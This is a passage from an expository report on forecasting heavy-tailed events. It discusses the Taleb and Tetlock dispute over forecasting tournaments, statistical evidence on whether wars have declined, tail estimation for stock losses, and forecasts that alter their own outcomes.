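Frederiksen and colleagues recommend subsampling, which means computing the same statistic on many short runs of consecutive cases and using the spread of those results in place of ±1.96. This works well when κ is 1.5 or more but needs a great deal of data when κ is near 1. They applied the standard test and subsampling to ten ways of forecasting the daily risk of the South Korean won against the dollar, using 6,333 days from 2000 to 2025. With the standard test, they found one sophisticated model better than all nine others. With subsampling, they could no longer rule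 out that simple forecasts based on a moving window of recent days were equally good.

### Taleb against forecasting tournaments

The best-known track records in forecasting come from tournaments that the American intelligence community sponsored in the 2010s. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's team won them, partly by identifying unusually accurate people whom it called superforecasters. In a statement on pandemic forecasts in June 2020, Taleb (2020) called the superforecasters' success a "masquerade". He objected that they forecast whether an event will happen, while the people at risk need to know how much harm it will do.

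Let X be the harm, and let P be the chance that it exceeds some level K. Every case above K does harm of at least K, plus some excess. The expected harm from such cases is therefore

K · P + ∫ P(X > x) dx, over all x above K.

A yes-or-no forecast covers only the first term. For a power law, the average case above K is κ/(κ − 1) times K, so the total is

K · P · κ/(κ − 1).

This is three times K · P at κ = 1.5 and infinite at κ = 1. The last column of the table caps harm at 8,000 times K. For a pandemic, if K is a million deaths, that cap is the world population of 8 billion.

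| κ | Expected harm above K, as a multiple of K · P | The same with a ceiling of 8,000 K |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 7 |
| 1 | infinite | 10 |
| 0.5 | infinite | 178 |

Two threats with the same P can differ a hundredfold in expected harm, and a perfect record on yes-or-no questions does not show which is more harmful. Taleb adds, based on his work with Cirillo, that pandemics have κ below 1. He calls quantities with κ of 1 or less "not forecastable" because their averages never settle, and as a rule of thumb he extends this to κ of up to 2.5. He writes that at κ of about 1.13, an average needs 10^14 observations to be as reliable as an average of 30 observations from a bell curve.

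In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply to a later paper in which Taleb and two co-authors repeated the charge. They say the organisers never meant the tournaments to measure tails. The organisers wanted to improve analysts' answers to questions that would soon have a clear outcome, and chose events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Over four years and more than 400 questions, the winning team's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors, which included a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

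They also argue that accuracy and caution are separate matters. A decision-maker can choose how readily to sound the alarm, and a better forecaster gives fewer false alarms at any level of caution. They illustrate the difference with curves based loosely on tournament results.

| Share of real threats caught | False alarms, superforecasters | False alarms, regular forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
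| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

Superforecasters' advantage over regular forecasters shrinks as the decision-maker becomes more cautious and as real threats become rarer. Someone who insists on catching 99% of threats will respond to nearly everything, whoever makes the forecasts. If one threat in a hundred is real and the decision-maker accepts catching half of the real ones, about one alarm in 33 is real with superforecasters and one in 62 with regular forecasters. If their skill carries over to rare events, superforecasters would still nearly halve the number of false alarms.

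In their strongest argument, they ask what a prudent American president would have done differently in the autumn of 2019 if warning signs had raised the probability of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. Suppose that preparing costs 0.1 K and would prevent all the harm. Under the formula for expected harm, at κ = 1.5 the expected harm is 0.03 K when P is 1% and 0.3 K when P is 10%, so preparing is worthwhile only at the higher probability. At κ = 0.5 with the ceiling, the expected harm is 1.8 K even when P is 1%, so preparing is worthwhile either way. A better estimate of P can therefore change the decision unless the tail is heavy enough, and the precaution cheap enough, that preparing is worthwhile at either probability.

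Taleb had already answered this in his statement, arguing that uncertainty makes precaution easier to justify. In his example, a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill gets off the plane without first estimating the chance of a crash. For threats that can multiply and endanger everyone, he wants "evidence of no harm" before accepting the risk. The later paper limits the rule to heavy-tailed processes of this kind and acknowledges that some claims of risk are frivolous, as some lawsuits are.

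Tetlock and colleagues respond that a rule for sorting serious claims from frivolous ones must rest on a judgement of probability, whether or not anyone states it. Otherwise, anyone with a frightening enough story could stop genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. This seems right, because although leaving the plane is easy, no society can take full precautions against every threat that someone can describe. The mathematics of heavy tails doesn't determine how implausible a story must be before a society can ignore it.

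Taleb's algebra shows that success on yes-or-no questions is no evidence of skill at estimating expected harm. But he overreaches when he calls the chance of passing a threshold "uninformative for risk", since the formula multiplies everything else by that chance. He also claims that finance and insurance never use such probabilities to manage risk. Lerch and colleagues, however, describe forecasting high quantiles as common practice in financial risk management, and those forecasts also ignore how far losses go beyond a threshold.

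Tetlock and colleagues admit that nobody had tested whether tournament skill extends to rare catastrophes, and that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the gains to fall towards zero as events become rarer. The number of questions needed to detect any gain also rises.

Both sides accept that forecasts of catastrophes need more than the single probabilities used in tournaments, and Tetlock and colleagues suggest asking for a whole distribution of outcomes. Asking two yes-or-no questions would be a start. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of harm above K and a 0.4% chance of harm above 10 K, the implied tail exponent κ is log₁₀(10/0.4), or 1.4, and the expected harm from events above K is 3.5 times K · P, where P is the 10% chance. If the second answer is 0.8%, κ is 1.1 and the multiple is 11. If 0.8% is correct, it would take about 1,900 independent questions to favor it over 0.4%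 at odds of 20 to 1.

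## When the process changes

A forecaster with an excellent record can still fail if the process generating the outcomes changes. Forecasts of attacks, storms and start-ups all extrapolate from the past, and most assume the process is stationary. That assumption can fail in three ways, and heavy tails make each one hard to detect.

### Rate, scale and tail index

Suppose that events arrive at a rate of λ a year and that their sizes follow a power law with tail index κ and scale s, the size from which the tail starts. The expected number of events of size x or more in T years is

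N(x) = λT · (x/s)^(−κ).

A change in the rate λ makes events of every size more or less frequent. A change in the scale s multiplies every size by the same factor. A change in κ alters the number of very large events for each ordinary large one. The table shows a change of each kind for interstate wars, starting from Clauset's fit of κ = 0.53 above 7,061 battle deaths.

| Change | Wars above 7,061 deaths | Wars above 1 million | Wars above 16.6 million, the size of the Second World War |
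|---|---|---|---|
| Half as many wars | −50% | −50% | −50% |
| Every war half as deadly | −31% | −31% | −31% |
| κ rises from 0.53 to 0.70 | none | −57% | −73% |

Halving the deadliness of every war removes less than a third of the very large ones, because with a tail this heavy, many of them are more than twice the size needed to count as very large. Among large wars, the effect looks the same as a lower rate of war, because λ and s appear in the formula only as the product λ · s^κ. To tell whether wars became rarer or smaller, we also need data on small wars.

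A change in κ leaves its own pattern, but only in the rarest events. Since the standard error of κ is about κ/√n, a test at the 5% level needs about 100 wars above the threshold on each side of the change to have an even chance of telling 0.53 from 0.70. Wars that large have begun about 28 times a century, so each side would need about 360 years of data.

Comparing averages before and after a suspected change does not work either, because when κ is below 1, the averages of two halves of a record can easily differ tenfold even if the process has not changed.

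### Interstate war as a constant process

Richardson's model of war keeps the rate, the scale and κ fixed. Clauset tested it on the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War, a database of conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The 51 largest wars fit the power law well (p = 0.78 in a simulation test). The gaps between wars fit a constant rate less well (p = 0.13, slightly above the usual cut-off of 0.1).

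He calls the deadliest quarter of the wars large, meaning those that killed at least 26,625 soldiers. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, or one every 2.7 years. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. This lull is the "long peace", a phrase the historian John Gaddis coined in 1986.

To test whether the quiet period was unusual, Clauset kept the real starting years and gave each war a new size, drawn at random from the 95 recorded sizes. In 62% of these artificial histories, a stretch of at least 64 years had five or fewer large wars. A burst as violent as that of 1914–1939 appeared in 11%. By this test, the quiet period was not unusual, and the world wars were only mildly surprising.

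The 62% is the chance that such a calm turns up somewhere in the record, which is the right comparison for someone who noticed the calm before asking about it. For someone with an independent reason to expect a change around 1940, the relevant figure is the chance that only five of the 24 large wars would fall in those particular 64 years, which is about 10% at a constant rate. That is suggestive but not enough to reject the constant-rate model.

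In these data, nine large wars began between 1823 and 1913, about one every ten years. The decades after 1940 were only slightly quieter than the nineteenth century, and 1914–1939 stands out from both.

If nothing has changed, Clauset puts the chance of another war as deadly as the Second World War at 43% per century. About 28 wars a century pass 7,061 deaths, and with the fitted κ of 0.53, each has a chance of (16.6 million/7,061)^(−0.53), or 1.6%, of growing that large. These fitted values give 0.46 expected wars per century and a 37% chance of at least one. Raising κ by one standard error, 0.07, lowers that chance to 23%, and reducing κ by the same amount raises it to 55%. Uncertainty about κ therefore raises the average chance, which probably explains part of the gap between 37% and 43%.

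Clauset also estimated that the peace would have to last about 100 years past 2003 to count as evidence of a change, if large wars keep starting every 12.8 years. He concludes that any change since 1945 cannot have been dramatic, though his data do not rule out a smaller one.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion with a simpler calculation. According to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, he counted an average of two systemic wars per century over the past five hundred years, or a 2% chance per year. At that rate, the chance of 70 years without one is 0.98^70, or 24%, and it takes 150 years for the chance to fall below 5%.

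### Those who find a change

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case for a decline in war in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). According to a review of Braumoeller's book on the website of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), Pinker describes a jagged, reversible decline that came mostly after 1945, not the steady fall over centuries that critics sometimes attribute to him. He also accepted the mathematics of the tail, and wrote that a war with 100 million dead is "extremely unlikely but not astronomically unlikely".

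Statisticians have since looked for the date of a change instead of assuming one. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, also used the Correlates of War but modelled wars of every size, not only the largest. Hjort's slides at the University of Oslo give a formula of this type. In this report's symbols it is

P(X ≤ x) = [w/(1 + w)]^a, with w = ((x − 1,000)/s)^κ.

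For very large x, the chance of exceeding x is close to the power law a · (s/x)^κ. Fitting the model to the small wars as well makes it possible to estimate the scale separately from the rate.

They found that the most likely date of a change was 1950, when the Korean War began. An earlier analysis, described in PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, had pointed to 1965. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the date could also be 1945 or the end of the Vietnam War, but that the difference in deaths before and after is clear.

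Much of the risk of the largest wars can remain even when typical wars become much smaller. Nygård told Science Norway that wars after Korea killed a quarter as many people as those before. If this means that the scale fell fourfold and κ stayed the same, the number of wars above any large size would fall to 4^(−0.53), or 48%, of what it was. The chance of another war the size of the Second World War would drop from 43% to about 24% per century.

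The date of a change is hard to estimate. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, first tested the available methods on simulated records of 600 wars in which κ jumped from 1.05 to 1.55 halfway through. Most methods did not find exactly one change, and reporting too many was common. One of the best, which looks for at most one change, typically missed the true position by 39 wars. Wars of all kinds have begun about three times a year, so this is an error of about 13 years, even though the simulated change in κ was large.

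Fagan and colleagues then used a method that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and found changes in the real data around 1910 and 1950, and also around the 1830s and 1994. The world wars fall between 1910 and 1950, so those two dates fit the view that the early twentieth century was the exception at least as well as they fit the view that the world has been on a new path since 1950.

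### A better list of wars

A change in how events are recorded can look like a change in the process that produces them. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel argue in *After the Hemoclysm* that the Correlates of War dataset makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful. For the period before the League of Nations, it counts a war as interstate only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. It therefore lists no interstate wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and none involving China until 1884, although the Opium Wars came earlier.

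They use Project Mars instead, a newer database of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, with no requirement that the fighters be states.

| Period | Conventional wars per year | Wars with over 100,000 killed in action | Years per war of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1899 | 1.5 | 3 | 33 |
| 1900–1950 | 1.04 | 7 | 7 |
| 1951–2011 | 0.80 | 4 | 15 |

The fall in the overall rate of wars is hard to dismiss as chance. The average rate for 1800–1950 would have produced 82 wars in 1951–2011, but there were 49, a gap that would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The evidence is weaker when the comparison is with the rate for 1900–1950 alone (p = 0.07). For wars above the median size of 4,178 killed, the earlier rate would have produced 40, and there were 28 (p slightly above 0.03).

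The evidence for a decline disappears among the largest wars. Ten wars killed more than 100,000 people in the 151 years up to 1950. At that rate, the next 61 years would have had 4.0, and they had 4. Spagat and colleagues caution that their test has little power at such sizes. If the true rate had halved, only a count of zero would have been low enough to show it, and the chance of that would have been 13%. The record shows a decline at sizes where wars are numerous, but it can neither show nor exclude one among the largest wars, which matter most to a forecast of catastrophe.

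They also consider history. Both superpowers learned from the Korean War that trying to overturn the other's sphere of influence by force was very dangerous, and limited war became a familiar idea. This gives a reason apart from the battle deaths to expect a change around 1950, so the date is less arbitrary. They cautiously expect the next few decades to resemble 1951–2011 more than 1800–1950.

Braumoeller finds a different trend in rates. In passages that Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019) quotes, he reports that the typical rate at which states started conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half. He finds no significant change in how deadly wars are once they begin. His counts may be consistent with those of Project Mars, because states can start many conflicts that never become wars. But a forecaster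 who used the rate of small clashes to predict the rate of large wars would have got the direction of change wrong for most of two centuries.

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal argues that battle deaths exaggerate the decline of war because better medicine now saves soldiers who would once have died of their wounds. This is a change in scale, but it also looks like a drop in the rate of wars, because some that would once have reached the fixed minimum of 1,000 deaths now fall short. Spagat and colleagues accept the effect but count it as part of the decline. Which view is right depends on whether the forecast is of the amount of fighting or the number of deaths.

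### Deaths or deaths per head

Much of the dispute is about whether to divide deaths by the world's population, which roughly quadrupled between the middle of the nineteenth century and the late 1980s. If the absolute sizes of wars had followed an unchanging power law with κ = 0.53, the number of wars above any given death rate would still have fallen to 4^(−0.53), or about 48%, of its earlier level, because dividing by population changes the scale.

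van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, shows how much this matters. He took 570 wars between and within states from 1816 to 2007, split them at each possible year, and estimated the probability that the share of wars above a given size was lower afterwards. With absolute deaths, the average probability across sizes never passed 0.37. With deaths per head, it stayed above 0.66 for every split from 1940 on and was highest for 1947.

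A probability of 0.66 is only about two-to-one odds. His method also understates any change, because it compares the old wars with a mixture of old and new ones. Even so, the gap between the two measures is much larger than any difference caused by the choice of year.

Clauset objects that dividing by world population assumes every person adds equally to violence everywhere, so that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. This is a fair objection if the measure is meant to describe how wars work. But it is also a strong assumption that population has no effect on the size of wars. Richardson expected the number of wars to grow as the 0.57th power of population, so that it would more than double when population quadrupled. He found a slight fall instead, and took this to suggest, but not prove, that humanity had become less warlike.

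The right measure depends on what the forecaster wants to know. Deaths per head estimate the risk to an average person, and the decline since 1950 is fairly well supported on that measure. A government estimating the chance of a war that kills ten million people needs total deaths, and the evidence of a decline by that count is weak.

Clauset is puzzled that the absolute record looks so constant when states, weapons and population have changed so much. He suggests that opposite trends may have cancelled out, with fewer wars in Europe and more in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. If so, the constant rate is a coincidence, and forecasters have no reason to expect it to last.

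### The wars since 2003

Clauset's series and one of the Oslo analyses stop in 2003 because PRIO had registered no later conflict that met its definition of an interstate war. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 ended that period without interstate wars, and the war's size is far above Clauset's threshold for a large war.

The war in Ukraine weakens the case for a decline less than it seems to. If it is the only interstate war since 2003 to pass 26,625 battle deaths, then six of the 25 large wars since 1823 began in the 87 years from 1940 to 2026. At a constant rate, the chance of so few is about 4%. It was 10% when the record stopped in 2003, and it fell because nearly two decades then passed without a large war. One more large war would raise it to 7.5%. The result depends on how a database classifies a single conflict, and on the choice of 1940, which people made after seeing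 the record. Still, it shows that comparing rates directly could give an answer well before Clauset's hundred years are up.

Spagat and colleagues made a similar calculation for the twenty years after 2011. Four wars in the top quarter by size during that period would remove the statistical evidence of a decline among wars that large, and they think the war in Ukraine is almost surely one of them. Death counts for all violent conflict are higher, but they can't be compared with a record of wars between states. Asia Times, for example, reports about 240,000 deaths in 2025 from conflicts of every kind.

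The absence of a war the size of the Second World War since 1945 is only weak evidence that the risk has fallen. If such a war comes once in 161 years on average, as Clauset's model implies, the chance of 81 years without one is 60%. If the risk has fallen to a tenth of that, the chance is 95%. This record therefore favours the lower risk by a factor of only 1.6, which would raise a forecaster's confidence in it from 50% to 61%. Most of that confidence has to come from other evidence, such as the effects of nuclear weapons and alliances.

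Even strong confidence that the risk has fallen leaves a sizeable risk. Someone who is 80% sure that it has fallen tenfold, and otherwise accepts Clauset's 43%, should put the chance per century at about 13%. Two thirds of that comes from the 20% chance that nothing changed.

### Tracking a tail that moves

Financial markets provide thousands of days of data, so researchers can estimate how the tail changes over time. They usually do this by applying the Hill estimator to a moving window. *Time-Varying Tails* (Li and Peng, 2026) applies this method to daily losses on the S&P 500 from 1990 to 2026, using the 50 largest losses in each 500-day window. The estimate of κ ranged from 1.3 to 4.2. Taken literally, the lowest estimates imply that the variance of losses was sometimes infinite.

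Most of that movement is not real. Large losses come in clusters, so 50 of them carry less information than 50 independent ones, and overlapping windows make noise look like long trends. Changes in scale can also look like changes in shape. Li and Peng simulated 9,000 values with a constant κ of 4 and doubled the scale for a tenth of the period. Around the doubling, an estimator whose threshold changed from day to day estimated κ at about 6.7.

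Their remedy is to use a single threshold u for everything in the window. For a power law with any scale s below u,

P(X > y | X > u) = (y/s)^(−κ) / (u/s)^(−κ) = (y/u)^(−κ).

The scale cancels, so a volatile month contributes more large losses but does not distort the shape of their distribution. The same property hides a change of scale in a list of large wars, but here it is useful. In the simulation, the new estimates of κ stayed between about 3.6 and 4.5.

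For the real losses, κ then ranged only from 2.4 to 4.6, and a formal test could not reject a constant value (p = 0.22). Li and Peng then divided each day's loss by the volatility that a standard model expected for that day. After this adjustment, the test rejected a constant κ (p = 0.02 or less), although the result weakened when they used fewer extreme days. The scale of losses rises in a crisis, but the tail was no heavier than in calm periods.

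They tested how much this helps by forecasting, for each of 6,656 days from 2000 to June 2026, the loss that the next day should have a 1% chance of exceeding. With an accurate method, losses would exceed the forecast on about 67 days.

| Method | Days beyond the forecast | Share of days, 2008–09 crisis | Share of days, 2020 crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted once, on 1990–1999 | 123 | 10.7% | 50% |
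| Threshold updated daily, κ fixed | 78 | 3.9% | 42% |
| Threshold and κ both updated | 87 | 4.8% | 38% |

Updating the threshold, which follows the scale, produced nearly all of the improvement, and updating κ as well made the total slightly worse. But when each forecast used only the latest 2,500 days, updating both worked better, with 75 days beyond the forecast compared with 111 when κ stayed fixed. No method solved the problem of crises, and the bad days still came in clusters under all of them.

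The advantage of tracking scale also depends on how far beyond the threshold the forecast extends. A loss d times rarer than one at the threshold u has a size of u · d^(1/κ). In this test d was between 2.2 and 7.9, so mistaking a 1/κ of 0.3 for 0.4 raises the forecast by 8% to 23%. For a loss expected one day in 10,000, the same mistake would raise it by about 70%. Doubling the scale doubles the forecast at every distance, and the error in 1/κ has as large an effect only when d reaches about 1,000. Forecasters of stock losses can therefore concentrate on scale. Forecasters of world wars extrapolate far enough for κ to matter most, but they have far too few cases to detect a change in it.

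Maia, Castro-Camilo and Browell (2026) make the same compromise in *Probabilistic forecasting of weather-driven faults in electricity networks*. Their model lets the scale of the tail vary with the weather forecast but keeps its shape constant, because estimating a changing shape would require data on many more extreme days than each district has.

### Changes in who becomes prominent

The process that picks winners can also change, even when the number of winners is fixed. The Billboard Hot 100, the main American song chart, has had a hundred places every week since 1958. Lech, Lehmann and Juul (2024) examined 65 years of the chart in *Is it getting harder to make a hit?* Number-one songs now stay on it three times as long as in the 1960s, while songs near the bottom drop out faster than ever. Fewer new artists get in, and established ones hold more of the places.

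The average song stayed on the chart for about 10 weeks at first, 20 weeks in the mid-2000s and about 10 again recently. Since the chart has 5,200 weekly places a year, the number of different songs on it must have fallen from about 520 a year to 260 and then risen back. A forecaster who used the base rate from the mid-2000s would now expect half as many charting songs as there are. Reaching the chart also means less than it did, because the median song now lasts less than five weeks.

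The number of candidate songs has also grown sharply. Lech and colleagues cite reports of more than 100,000 new songs a day on Spotify, or 36 million a year. At most about one in 70,000 of them can reach the Hot 100. Similarly, the base rate of a startup's funding round changes with the state of the venture market as well as with the startups themselves.

Forecasts based on early signals also go out of date. In the chart's first three decades, songs usually took longer to reach their peak than to drop off the chart afterward. Top-ten songs now spend about twice as long on the chart after their peak as before it. A model trained on the older songs would predict that today's biggest hits leave the chart sooner than they do.

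It is harder to tell whether the tail of popularity became heavier, because a chart records ranks, not sales. The top song could have twice or twenty times the audience of the next, and the chart would look the same. Some of the change also comes from Billboard's rules, which remove a song that has spent 20 weeks on the chart once it falls below 50th place. This produces an artificial cluster of songs that last exactly 20 weeks.

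### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can change the process it predicts. Suppose a disaster has a 15% chance of happening if nobody prepares, preparation halves that chance, and the authorities prepare whenever a forecast reaches 10%. Any forecast of 10% or more then lowers the true chance to 7.5%, while any lower forecast leaves it at 15%, so no single number the forecaster could announce would be correct.

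The solution is to give two forecasts, 15% without preparation and 7.5% with it. Only one can be tested, because only one situation will occur. A forecaster whose warnings work will also look like an alarmist, because the disasters they warned about never happened. Heavy tails make this worse, since disasters are so rare even without warnings that nobody can tell a successful warning from a false alarm.

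Forecasts of success tend to err the other way. The songs with false download counts showed that popularity rankings influence what people choose, so a forecast that a song will be a hit can help make it one. Suppose a respected investor names startups at random, each with a 2% chance of success, and the endorsement attracts enough money and staff to raise that chance to 5%. The investor's list would show a lift of 2.5 with no skill at all. Some of the threefold lift of leading venture capital firms may come from this effect, but we cannot tell how much from their track records.

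The problem is smaller when the people who act on a forecast can't affect what it predicts. Engineers at a Scottish electricity company used the fault forecasts of Maia and colleagues in a trial from October 2024 to March 2025. Having repair crews ready shortens the power cuts but barely affects how many lines the wind brings down. The number of faults is therefore still a fair test of the forecast, but the length of the cuts would not be.

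Where people can affect the outcome, a forecaster can measure how much forecasts influence it by withholding some at random and comparing the results, much as Music Lab compared listeners who saw download counts with listeners who did not. A music service or an investor with thousands of candidates could do this. Nobody can do it for wars, because a warning reaches every government at once and we can't observe what would have happened without it.
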